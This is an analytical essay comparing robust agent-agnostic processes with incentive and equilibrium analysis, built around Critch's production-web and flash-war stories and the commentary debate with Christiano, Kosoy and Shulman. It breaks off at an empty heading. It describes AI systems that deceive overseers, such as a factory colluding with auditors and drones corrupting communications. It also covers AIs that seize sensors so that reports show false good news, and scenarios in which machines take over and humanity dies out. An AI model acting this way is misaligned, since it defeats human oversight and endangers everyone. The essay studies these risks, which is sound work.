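# Whether robust agent-agnostic processes explain more than incentive and equilibrium analysis

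## The claim, the objection and how to compare them

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many agents that tends to the same outcome whichever agents carry it out, and that recovers when one of them is disturbed. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, company, government or AI system. Andrew Critch introduced the term to the study of catastrophic AI risk in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors or AI systems and none of them dominates. The paper describes several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. In the best known, the "production web", companies automate under competitive pressure until their trade with one another no longer sustains human life.

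Much technical work on AI safety tries to make a given system do what its owner wants. If Critch is right, that work could succeed on many systems without preventing the catastrophe, which would come from how the systems and their owners interact. Critics answer that the concept is too vague to be useful, or that economists have used it for decades under other names.

### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them is distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead and follow at different points in the walk, with whoever is in front choosing the way, and the group still arrives.

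Critch also uses the walk to argue that talking the whole group out of going to the restaurant may be easier than keeping one member out. Someone who stays out alone loses the company of friends, whereas a group that changes its mind together only gives up the restaurant. He suspects that some dangerous processes involving AI work the same way. If so, aligning or shutting down one system or company would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it.

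Critch expects a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) to have a control loop, meaning feedback that pushes the process back on course after a disturbance. His main example is competitive pressure, in which producers that slow down lose ground to those that don't, whoever they are. He wonders whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust", and it probably would, since the straggler in the example leaves the group before she returns to it. A RAAP is not harmful by definition. Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition among regulators of AI, which he reads as an attempt to set up a RAAP that protects society.

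DeepMind's safety team restated the idea in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), a survey of ways AI might cause catastrophe. In its version, the outcome of the process does not depend much on which agents take part "or how they work". Critch's own definition is narrower and concerns only who performs which step. The difference matters because an AI system with better aims works differently, so under DeepMind's definition, better aims would not change the outcome much.

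### The objection and the reply

The charge of vagueness is roughly that almost every large bad outcome involves many people, few of whom could have prevented it alone, so a label for such outcomes will fit nearly anything and explain very little. *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue, makes this objection to a related idea, "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 name for competition that drives people to sacrifice the things they value. One could just as well blame the world's troubles on "Mot", a lack of technology. That sounds silly, because no force is holding technology back; science is hard. A speaker then asks why the same objections do not count against blaming everything on a lack of coordination. Critch names Alexander's essay as a less direct relative of his own concept, so the question applies to his concept too.

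The other form of the objection is that the concept restates economics. Arepo (2024), in *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*, describes a common complaint that the online communities Critch was writing for coin terms for things academics have already studied better. Some explanations of the concept invite this complaint. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote as tkgilbert that in an agent-agnostic setting, roles such as producer and consumer explain more than particular agents do. He concluded that one should look at whether monopolies exist, where regulation fits in, whether the regulated are likely to capture the regulator, and whether there are unions. Economists who study industries already work on questions like these.

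The complaints that the concept has no content and that it repeats the textbook are compatible, because they can apply to different parts of the idea. The combined objection is that the precise parts are already in the textbook and anything the idea adds to them is imprecise.

Critch already concedes part of this. He lists predecessors, calls wars and economies relatively obvious examples, and describes preventing harmful RAAPs as a task of mechanism design, a branch of economics. He wants to add attention to two features together, the forces that keep a process running and the fact that its steps don't depend on who performs them. He also complains that there is little overlap between the researchers who think technically about AI catastrophe and those who think technically about agent-agnostic phenomena.

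Defenders also argue, without relying on novelty, that some failures survive every single-agent fix, meaning any change to one AI system or one company that leaves the rules between agents as they were. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for advanced AI, calls such failures "structural risks". It defines them as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that a change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The plan excludes these risks on the ground that the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

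Not everyone accepts that the failures in Critch's stories belong in this category. The doubt concerns intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its user or owner wants. Researchers call the case of one system and one user single-single alignment. Several commenters think Critch's failures would no longer threaten human existence once single-single alignment was solved, and the *Threat Model Literature Review* lists this objection as the main weakness of his account. Two later reviewers of Critch's post were similarly divided. One ranked it among the most important ever written on the subject because it shows that catastrophe does not require an agent that takes over the world. The other agreed that problems without such an agent exist, but thought the biggest ones come from agency and called the post a distraction from them.

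### Two firms and a human reviewer

A small game introduces the economic vocabulary and illustrates both sides' point. Two rival firms use AI to decide who gets a loan. Each can keep a human who reviews the AI's decisions, or drop the review to save time and money. The numbers are what each firm earns.

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
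| **Firm A drops review** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Incentive analysis explains an outcome by what each participant gains or loses from each available action. Suppose firms A and B each choose whether to keep or drop review. If B keeps review, A earns 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore earns one more by dropping review, whatever B does. B has the same payoffs, so both firms drop review and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it.

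An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. Both firms dropping review is an equilibrium, since a firm that brought its reviewer back alone would fall from 2 to 1. If both firms keep review, either could move from 3 to 4 by dropping it, so that is not an equilibrium. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. According to a conversation on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the suspects can escape the dilemma only if they can make some kind of unbreakable agreement. A bargaining failure occurs when parties do not reach an agreement that would leave all of them better off, as when the two firms end up at 2 each.

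Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a wanted outcome. Suppose a regulator charges 1.5 to any firm that drops review. If its rival keeps review, a firm now earns 2.5 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 0.5 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Each firm does better to keep its reviewers whatever the other does, so both earn 3 and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 1 would work, because without a charge a firm gains only 1 by dropping review.

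The analysis so far has counted only the firms' payoffs. Suppose that unreviewed decisions also wrongly deny loans to some applicants. The applicants' loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in choosing it. This problem is separate from the firms' dilemma. If each firm's payoff in the table were 3.5 when both drop review, the firms would no longer face a dilemma and would have no reason to agree to bring the reviewers back, but the applicants would still bear the loss.

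With the original numbers, if another firm with the same things to gain and lose replaces firm A, it drops review as well, because the reasoning never depended on A's character or history. If one firm is ordered to keep its reviewer for a year, the other still does better without one, and the first drops review again when the order lapses, like the straggler rejoining the walk. The result is also the same if either firm, or both, has an AI that serves its owner perfectly, because the AI recommends dropping review as the action that earns its owner more. The AI may notice that both owners would gain from a deal, and may even propose one, but a binding deal changes the rules between the firms, and a better AI on one side does not change those rules.

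Defenders of the concept can point out that the harm persists if either firm is replaced or either AI is aligned, but goes away when the rules change. Critics can respond that a four-cell table from introductory game theory was enough to show this, without a new term.

Game theory can also express the idea of a direction that no participant chose. Some months before Critch's post, Chris van Merwijk (2020), in *Moloch games*, proposed using an existing class of games, potential games, to model what the dynamics of a group "want" as distinct from what its members want. In a potential game, each combination of actions can be given a single number such that, when one player alone switches actions, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the two firms, this number is how many of them have dropped review. A firm that drops review gains 1 whatever its rival does, and the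 count rises by 1. Both firms therefore drop review, and the count rises from 0 to 2 while their combined earnings fall from 6 to 5 to 4.

The game is played only once, and repeating it can reverse the result. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the 2014 essay, argues that true prisoner's dilemmas are rare, because people mostly meet again and cooperation can then be an equilibrium. Suppose each firm keeps its reviewer as long as the other does, and drops review for good after a breach. A firm that drops its reviewer first gains 1 at once but loses 1 in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. This is worthwhile only if the firm values a payoff in the next round at less than half of the same payoff now. A more patient firm keeps its reviewer, provided each firm can see what the other is doing, which may not hold when review is internal to a company. Both firms dropping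 review in every round is also an equilibrium, so the payoffs alone do not determine which outcome occurs.

Some RAAPs, such as the walk to the restaurant, are not prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose two friends each get 2 from eating together, at either of two places, and nothing from eating alone. Neither gains by leaving the other, so the walk is robust. If they agree to go to the second place instead, neither gains by turning back, so the agreement holds without enforcement. Two firms that agreed to restore review would each gain by cheating, so they would also need a charge, a binding contract or the prospect of retaliation. Critch's remark that a whole group can be easier to turn than one member fits the friends much better than the firms. His term covers both cases, and only incentive analysis tells them apart, which is a fair point for the critics.

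### Four questions

No general argument is likely to settle whether the concept earns its place. Particular cases might, and these questions bring out what a case supports:

1. Does the process description predict anything the incentive model does not?
2. Does the outcome survive replacing the participants?
3. Does it point to a different remedy?
4. Would the harm vanish if each AI did what its user wanted?

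Prediction is the hardest test for the defenders. Critch holds that someone who spots a control loop such as competitive pressure can foresee a tendency, such as automated systems replacing people, without knowing in detail how it will happen. This is an advantage over a narrative about particular companies, but not yet over an economist with a payoff table, who doesn't need those details either. To pass the test, defenders have to use roles and loops to predict something the payoffs leave open, such as which of several equilibria will arise or how fast a process recovers after a shock. They plainly can't do this for the one-round game.

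The effect of replacing a firm depends on what the new firm values. If it has the same aims as the old one, the two-firm outcome stands. If its owner values human review for its own sake, at more than 1, it keeps its reviewer. The one-round game ends there, with the conscientious firm earning 1 and its rival 4. In an actual market, the poorer firm may then lose customers and close or sell out, and an owner who cares less about review may take its place. That would be a control loop, and a stronger kind of robustness than the table shows, because it would hold even when participants have different aims. Whether such a loop operates in a given case is an empirical question. Economists can model it too, but they have to include the entry and exit of firms in the model.

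Critch regards the agent-focused and agent-agnostic views as complementary, much as chemistry and biology are for the human body, and he proposes an intervention for each. The agent-focused intervention is to give all the agents strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. The agent-agnostic one is to lower competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary. But the charge on dropping review, which is an intervention of the second kind, was derived directly from the payoff table. A remedy supports the process description only where incentive analysis would have recommended a different remedy or none.

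The question about alignment addresses different opponents, who expect intent alignment to be almost enough to prevent harm. Shah and colleagues define structural risk by asking whether a change to one system would have prevented the harm. The test here is stricter because it supposes that every system serves its user at once, and a harm could survive the smaller change but not the larger one. The harm in the two-firm game survives both. The game therefore counts against the concept on prediction and remedy, but supports its defenders on replacement and alignment. A case can support the claim that alignment is not enough while undermining the claim that economics is not enough. The game is also very simple. Its AIs choose between two actions and cannot warn their owners, bargain with each other or call for a law, and critics of the production web think that AIs that really served their owners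 would do all of these things.

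## The production web story and the charge that its machines are misaligned

The AIs in the two-firm game could only recommend keeping or dropping a reviewer. In the production web they run whole companies, so they could warn their owners, make deals with each other or push for new laws. Critch tells several versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and much of the long exchange in the comments is about why the AIs do none of these things.

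### The story and its versions

Version 1a begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions to managers, who discover that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that hold back from using it lose ground to those that don't. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build nearly anything, until the group can run without companies outside it. Critch calls this group the production web. One member then develops software that also does engineering, including upgrades to the management software, and within a few years machines do all the work at most of these companies.

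For a while people do very well, with cheap and plentiful goods and generous retirement packages for departing staff. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits. Legal challenges fail because the test in antitrust policy is whether consumers are better off, and they are. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the companies' facilities are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, for anyone to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down, since the machines don't need them, and humanity dies out.

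In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and one company in the production web later develops the software that automates management. In version 1c, some banks automate too, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Then a few countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. Some people ask for a shutdown, but governments could carry it out only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In 1d, Critch's fast version, a handful of automated trading organisations appear in the first month and are covering the Earth with factories early in the second year.

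The characters and the order of events differ, but in every version automation increases greatly, humans lose control, and then they go extinct. Critch infers that competitive pressure to produce is the control loop behind all of the stories. If managers keep their jobs for longer, as in 1b, companies still gain by automating management later. If banks adapt, as in 1c, somebody still has to handle money at machine speed, and the result is the same whether a new bank or a newly automated old one does it. He adds that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because they find the background market forces realistic.

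The agreement among these stories is little evidence that real economies would converge in the same way, because Critch wrote the endings as well as the variations. One later reviewer also doubted that real companies are as consistently efficient as these. The versions also share more than competitive pressure. In each one, the companies only loosely aim at "maximizing production", and their true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that somebody once tuned to yield productive business practices. Machines with such objectives might ruin humanity even under much milder competition. To tell whether competition or the machines' objectives explain the outcome, one would need a version in which the companies compete just as hard but each machine's objectives match its owners'. The post doesn't contain one, and the commenters were in effect asking Critch to write it.

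Critch offers two explanations of the ending. In the agent-focused one, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. In the agent-agnostic one, competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded humans from controlling the world and then from existing. The first explanation is a reason to change what the agents want, and the second is a reason to reduce the pressure on them. He admits that nobody has yet worked out how much pressure would be tolerable in a given industry, or what its members would need to see to accept a new arrangement as more cooperative.

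His comparison of the two views to chemistry and biology doesn't require a RAAP to be anything beyond what the companies do, just as biologists don't posit forces that chemists have missed. Biology is useful because it makes predictions that nobody could practically work out molecule by molecule, for instance that children will resemble their parents. But economists also describe firms and prices without following every employee, so the analogy gives the process view no advantage over incentive analysis.

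### Where do the shareholders lose out?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the story looked like an ordinary alignment failure, since the management assistants were not serving their own users' goals. She acknowledged two other possible problems but saw neither in the story. The first was that several AIs, each aligned to a different user, might interact in a way that left all the users worse off, though careful design might prevent this. The second was that aligned AIs might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, and would then need to be safe without losing much performance.

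Critch said that he had the first of these in mind, and asked how she knew that the machines were misaligned. He would not accept an inference from the bad ending, but if she named a particular decision, he would explain how a well-aligned system could have made it. This was reasonable, because a bad outcome for everyone does not prove that anyone's AI disobeyed. In the two-firm game, both AIs serve their owners perfectly and both owners end up worse off than they could have been.

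Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took up the challenge and went through the decisions. He agreed that competition forces a company to automate, join the web and produce about as efficiently as possible, and that an aligned company would do the same. But competition does not determine what the owners do with the proceeds. He asked why a company whose machines all aim to benefit its shareholders would lose the ability to pay them, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. The machines in the story still manage to build factories and supply electricity, and he argued that aligned machines would put the same effort into securing food and oxygen if those were desperately short.

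Christiano also pointed out that the argument seems to apply to people. Humans compete and trade, and those who produce more gain influence, yet he thought most of what they make still ends up being things people want. Critch partly disagreed, saying that humanity was on a slippery slope and that many people already feel used by their employers in ways that have little to do with their own values. Christiano replied that this shows the economy serving some people better than others, which is a serious complaint but a different one from companies failing their own shareholders.

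Another commenter suggested that a company can raise its share price while harming its shareholders, either by poisoning the town where they live or by ruining a rival whose shares they also own. An AI that pursued the share price could therefore hurt its owners while appearing to work for them. This is a sound point about externalities, but it doesn't quite answer Christiano, because an AI that knew it was poisoning its owners and carried on would not be trying to do what they want, regardless of the share price. Aligned machines would produce the catastrophe only if each company contributed so little of the poison that stopping alone would leave its owners worse off. Critch answered by describing this kind of bargaining failure.

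### Boards that waive their check-ins

Critch said he had always meant the story as a bargaining failure and should have used the phrase more often. He then described the decision that the story had left out. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. Over time the board realises that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the machine to act without them. The machine may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the other boards to stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their machines manage to arrange it, and antitrust law may not help.

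This is the two-firm game with board meetings in place of human reviewers. Each company gains by dropping its meetings, whatever the others do, but they are all worse off when they all drop them. Critch describes the good ending as a bargain to stop this, which is the remedy incentive analysis would recommend. So when pressed for a mechanism, he supplied one from economics, which supports the critics on both prediction and remedy. But the mechanism does not require any machine to disobey, since the board ordered every step, and this supports Critch.

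Christiano did not accept that a machine is aligned if it keeps a board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants. He considered this a standard example of misalignment, and what one would expect if researchers made no progress on alignment. In his view, a helper who does good things only while someone is checking, and who knows that otherwise his actions will lead to your death, is not on your side. The machines in the story know they could do something much better for their owners, and they don't care. He granted that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

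Dropping the meetings is a trap only if the company does worse without them. If both firms in the game had earned 3.5 without reviewers, more than the 3 they earned with them, it would have been sensible for both to drop review. Better alignment moves the payoffs in that direction. A machine whose aims are closer to the board's needs less correcting, so the company loses less by dropping review. The dilemma Critch describes is therefore real, but its size depends on how well aligned the machines already are, and perfect alignment might remove it.

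One commenter traced the disagreement to how much effort a check-in takes. If a small team can correct the machine in a couple of days, it seems fair to call the machine slightly misaligned and to blame competition for the skipped check-in. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the machine, the fault lies with the machine. He guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still become uneconomic.

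### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch preferred to think of it as a quantity, because he expected alignment researchers to find ways to increase it but probably no way to guarantee that it is perfect. He argued that it is unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is effectively zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), not 1.

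The arithmetic is right, but it applies only where each loss carries over to the next step and nobody repairs it. A million separate decisions that are each 99.99% as good as the owner would like are still, on average, 99.99% as good. The multiplication better fits a system that designs its successor, which then designs another. Even there, if someone restores full alignment after every hundred steps, the figure never falls below 0.99. Critch's two replies are therefore stronger together than apart, because the boards in his story have cancelled the repairs. He did consider whether nearly aligned systems might correct themselves and converge on full alignment. He doubted that many systems would be close enough, and also that one could define "close enough" without considering how other parties bargain.

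A commenter gave a more precise example of nearly aligned machines. Two systems each give nine tenths of their weight to human values and one tenth to control of resources, and the only equilibrium between them is a ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable. Suppose that seizing some resource gains a system an amount *c* of control and harms human values by an amount *h*. The system seizes it only if 0.1*c* is more than 0.9*h*, so the gain in control must be over nine times the harm. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it must be over 99 times the harm. Better alignment therefore narrows the range of situations in which competition does damage, but does not eliminate it. The same commenter doubted the example for a different reason, suspecting that systems that are bad at bargaining would also be bad at acquiring resources.

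In these replies, whether the harm would vanish if each AI did what its user wanted depends on how well aligned the AIs are. Christiano's objections mostly stand if alignment is perfect. If it is only good, Critch's mechanism could erode it, though nobody in the exchange showed how fast that would happen.

### Could the machines arrange the bargain themselves?

Kosoy then restated Critch's argument in a form she found more convincing. Any method of aligning an AI with its user makes the AI somewhat less capable, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Under competition, uncooperative AIs either go out of business or give up alignment to keep pace. Cooperative AIs would make deals to preserve alignment. People will want to build cooperative AIs once they know how, because such deals are beneficial, so they lack only the technical knowledge.

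She saw a gap in this argument, too. If single-single alignment works, people can ask their AIs, even uncooperative ones, to design cooperative ones. And an uncooperative AI has a reason to make itself cooperative if it sees even a small chance that the others will do the same. Another commenter argued similarly that several automated chief executives, each reasoning alone, would take the problem to their boards, propose a scheme and look for partners.

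The two-firm game shows why a small chance could be enough. Suppose each AI can read the other's program, and firm A's AI rewrites itself to keep review only if firm B's is certain to keep it too. If B drops review regardless, A drops it too and earns 2, as before. If B has adopted the same rule, both can keep review and earn 3. A therefore loses nothing by rewriting, and gains 1 if B has adopted the same rule. If making the program readable lowers A's payoff by 0.1, the change is worthwhile when the chance that B has adopted the rule is above one in ten. However, both firms dropping review is also consistent with the rule, so the programs need some way to settle on the better outcome. Kosoy said the whole subject needed more research, but she thought it plausible that cooperation reduces to single-single alignment.

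Critch had partly conceded this in an earlier discussion. He wrote that an extremely well-aligned AI that could modify itself might make itself more transparent and fair at once, if its users needed that. But he preferred not to rely on this and wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, which he believed was necessary to get the risk of extinction below 3% or 1%. This is more a judgement about safety margins and timing than a reply to Kosoy's argument. Timing matters because a treaty may come too late if boards give up their check-ins before their AIs can design one.

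Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of AI, argued that governments could stop the catastrophe even if companies did not. The United States and China, whose economies were then worth over $20 trillion and $14 trillion, regulate companies, and powers like them invade small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction. If intent alignment worked well enough that AIs would not lie to their own leaders about a coming catastrophe, superhuman AI advisers would tell those leaders that they and everyone else were going to die. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain and rich enough to bear a large alignment tax while staying ahead of everyone smaller. He expected their motivation to resemble the fear of nuclear war more than the altruism that climate policy asks for. He said this would fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match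 the great powers before those powers could stop them.

This answers the boards' dilemma better than anything else in the thread, because it gives enforcement to parties that can compel the companies. It also shows that version 1c, in which countries compete to loosen their rules, leaves out what their own advisers are telling them. Shulman still gave competition an important role, calling it the main reason anyone would let inadequately aligned AIs run loose long enough to cause a catastrophe. He claimed that decent one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly gamble with the world even with good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

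### The estimates

Critch asked Shulman for a probability and offered his own estimates. Critch saw at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology and its safety until humanity goes extinct against its will. He saw at most about a 3% chance of a single system or group taking over the world. Both estimates had fallen considerably over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the dangers and governments had begun to press for regulation.

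Critch did not derive either number, and the comparison is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems. Shulman noted that the larger category would include a revolt by AI systems from more than one company. He added that competition could produce such a revolt when one party gained ground by releasing AIs without incurring the alignment tax. Someone could therefore accept Critch's 10% and still believe that misaligned machines account for nearly all of it.

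In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure includes the chance that alignment succeeds; if it failed as badly as possible, he expected to lose close to everything. His figure does not directly conflict with Critch's, because Critch estimated the chance of a certain kind of outcome, while Christiano estimated the average loss over all outcomes. A production web could count towards both.

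Critch illustrated how the race might go with obedient machines by describing two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture begins to favour efficient business over those values, too quietly to alarm either side's leaders. It makes A more productive and comes to dominate A's public debate. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders can no longer restrain the subculture, so B lets a similar subculture of its own grow. The AIs do what their users want throughout, but the users have stopped caring whether humanity survives.

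The original stories lacked this case, which holds even with perfect intent alignment. But it requires some powerful people to want, or at least tolerate, something close to the catastrophe. The story is therefore about which humans gain influence, a theme that recurs in later work on gradual disempowerment. It also depends on the subculture outcompeting everyone else, and Christiano asked why it would.

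### Are simple goals easier to bargain over?

Part of Critch's answer was that companies can agree on production more easily than on protecting human values, especially where that protection would reduce production. Over time, deals about output accumulate while attempts to agree on other things fail. He gave "humans having good relationships with their children" as an example of what loses out. He also drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with uniform values might outcompete groups with mixed ones because they coordinate better. He expected that B's easiest way to gain influence would often be to invest in A's subculture or copy it.

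Christiano thought this confused Wei Dai's groups, whose members share a goal and so give each other their discoveries, with the companies in the production web, which each want their own profit and influence. Suppose the United States and China both have industries making widgets. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms for nothing would do worse than one that sold them, and the market would select against it. Selling them at the best price would also benefit the United States. So he saw no reason why the two industries would cooperate any better than the two countries do, and asked for a concrete example.

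Critch didn't give him one. He replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained by it, and that the parts of each company that are good at making deals would be less aligned with human survival than the company as a whole, because selection favours speed and simplicity. He then said he would try to sort out the confusions in a new post. Christiano has the better of this exchange, because two firms that each want to maximise their own output have conflicting goals.

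Part of the idea still holds, however. It is easier to write a contract for ten thousand tonnes of steel than for a good childhood, because both sides can measure the steel. If deals mostly cover what people can measure, automated companies that share no goal could still become very good at trading measurable things while everything else went unprotected. Incentive analysis can easily explain this too, once the model includes what each party can verify.

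### The savings calculation

Critch's broader claim was that companies with no purpose beyond acquiring more resources tend to beat those that also care about people. He accepted that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but disputed that the advantage of ignoring them would be tiny early on, while several AI powers were still growing fast. Christiano thought that companies indifferent to people would win "very, very slowly". For example, if people save 99% of their income on average and he saves only 95%, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, his share will have fallen by about half.

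If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to saving, the saver's growth rate is 95/99, or about 96%, of the average. When average wealth has multiplied by 10,000, his has multiplied by 10,000^0.96, or about 6,900, so his share has fallen by about 31%. For it to fall by half, his savings rate would have to be about 91.5%. Christiano's figure was too high, and correcting it helps his case.

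The result is very sensitive to the savings rate, as the same formula shows:

| Share of income saved (average 99%) | Growth of own wealth | Share of the economy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano put the actual global savings rate at about 25%. People who went on saving at that rate would be ten times richer in absolute terms but own almost nothing in relative terms, which is roughly what Critch fears. But Christiano argued that they would not have to spend three quarters of a growing income, because keeping people safe at their current quality of life takes a fairly small, fixed amount.

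Suppose people who now save 25% of their income hold their spending at today's level while their rivals save everything. Out of every 100 they earn today, 75 goes on living costs and 25 compounds as fast as the rivals' money. When the rivals' income has grown tenfold, theirs has grown 3.25-fold, so their relative position is about a third of what it was. When the rivals' income has grown 10,000-fold, it is still a quarter. Most of the loss comes early, as Critch said it would, and then it nearly stops, as Christiano's argument requires. Losing three quarters of one's relative position could matter a great deal in a war, but it is still far from exclusion. Christiano added that taxes usually move more than this from high savers to low savers.

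"Slowly" here means slowly compared with the growth of the economy. If output doubled every year, 10,000-fold growth would take a little over 13 years. Even so, saving more is not enough for indifferent companies to win out as Critch describes. They must also earn more on what they invest. A company that reinvested as much as its rivals but grew at half their speed would end up with about 1% of its original share, the same as the 50% saver. Critch's boards cancel their check-ins because they fear this kind of handicap. Whether check-ins would slow a company's growth by anything like half is a question about the alignment tax, which Christiano expected to be the main disadvantage of preserving human values. He concluded that the pressures Critch describes are too weak to matter unless single-single alignment turns out to be hard.

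### What to work on

The two also drew opposite conclusions about where an additional researcher could help most. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on making their systems do what the companies want, because this is profitable, so he would have new researchers work on bargaining, fairness and transparency. He argued that progress on reliability mostly brings deployment forward. If companies release a product once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage, better research gets them to that standard sooner, and the standard does not depend on whether the whole economy remains safe for humans.

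That is one of the few testable predictions in the debate. A commenter on an earlier post of Critch's had already proposed an alternative, that companies release a system when its combined speed and reliability are good enough, in which case better reliability research does produce more reliable products. Christiano also thought that Critch's theory fit poorly with Critch's own story, where boards choose less reliably aligned technology because it is more capable. But his main reply was that alignment was neglected. Few people were working on it in 2021, a field takes time to grow, and customers would be content with systems that merely looked good in an audit, so profit might not push companies to make their systems safe enough.

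### Christiano's version, and a verdict on both

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post, which he called similar in many ways, reminded him to share it. Like Critch's, it begins with a boom in which AI runs factories, invests money and designs weapons that people understand less and less, but in Christiano's story people respond well.

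People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment plan, so they judge by results, and this goes wrong in small ways at first. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones corrupt the communications that would have revealed the loss of a city, then let the enemy take it. Each time, people fix the problem by penalising any result that later proves false and by adding cameras, satellites and auditors of the auditors. Governments pass regulations and sign treaties, which work as far as anyone can tell. But the AIs have learned to keep trouble out of the reports. Eventually they take over the sensors and data centres, and the reports show perfect news forever while humans are dead or powerless.

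Christiano's story also involves competition. Nobody can stop the boom alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and Americans prefer regulations that don't make them less competitive. But Christiano told Critch that the cause is the misalignment of every machine in the story, not interaction among machines that are trying to help people. He had deliberately assumed a more competent society and a somewhat harder alignment problem than he expected. One commenter took the story as a warning for anyone who hopes to manage imperfect AIs through constant oversight and better institutions, because the people in it try this and it works only for a time.

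Another week later, Rohin Shah reviewed the two stories together in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He found them similar and both plausible, though Critch presented the catastrophe as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented it as a failure of intent alignment. He thought each story needed both failures and would stop being plausible if either were removed or made much less severe.

Critch agreed, which is a significant concession because it means that the production web would probably not happen if all the machines did what their users wanted. It doesn't contradict his original claim that aligning a particular system or company would not be enough, since the other companies would still be competing. But it does mean that the production web, as written, can't show that structure alone is lethal. Christiano's story also can't show that misalignment alone is lethal, if people who coordinated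 well enough could have stopped the boom while they still understood it.

Shah leaned towards intent alignment as the better area for more technical research, but thought it mattered more which of the two a researcher found interesting. Critch enthusiastically agreed with that too, and complained that whenever he said alignment wasn't the only thing worth working on, people thought he was telling them to stop working on it.

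## An automated war started by a false alarm

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also includes the flash war, a story that is much shorter than the production web and depends less on the machines' goals.

Countries A and B each develop AI to monitor foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, hoping to deter the other from attacking. In version 1a, each country sets its system to respond to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies, with no human involved. A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In version 1b, teams of people monitor each system's output, under public instructions to respond to a perceived attack in the same way. A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, which leads to a war that kills everyone.

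Critch says that the two versions differ in who acts but share a RAAP, the deterrence of major threats with major threats. He accepts that either war could be called an accident and that better detectors would make it less likely. But a faulty detector is dangerous here only because it can trigger a threatened attack. If the countries trusted each other more, or had a way to back out of a crisis, the same malfunction might do little harm. "Accident" and "harmful RAAP" can therefore both correctly describe the same war, and each suggests a different way to prevent it. This seems right, but it hardly needs a new concept, since fire investigators already ask about both the spark and the fuel.

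Critch adds that a slower war would give peacemakers more chances to step in but could still kill everyone. Each side might reluctantly keep building robots to hunt the other's citizens until nobody was left.

### Officers who hesitate

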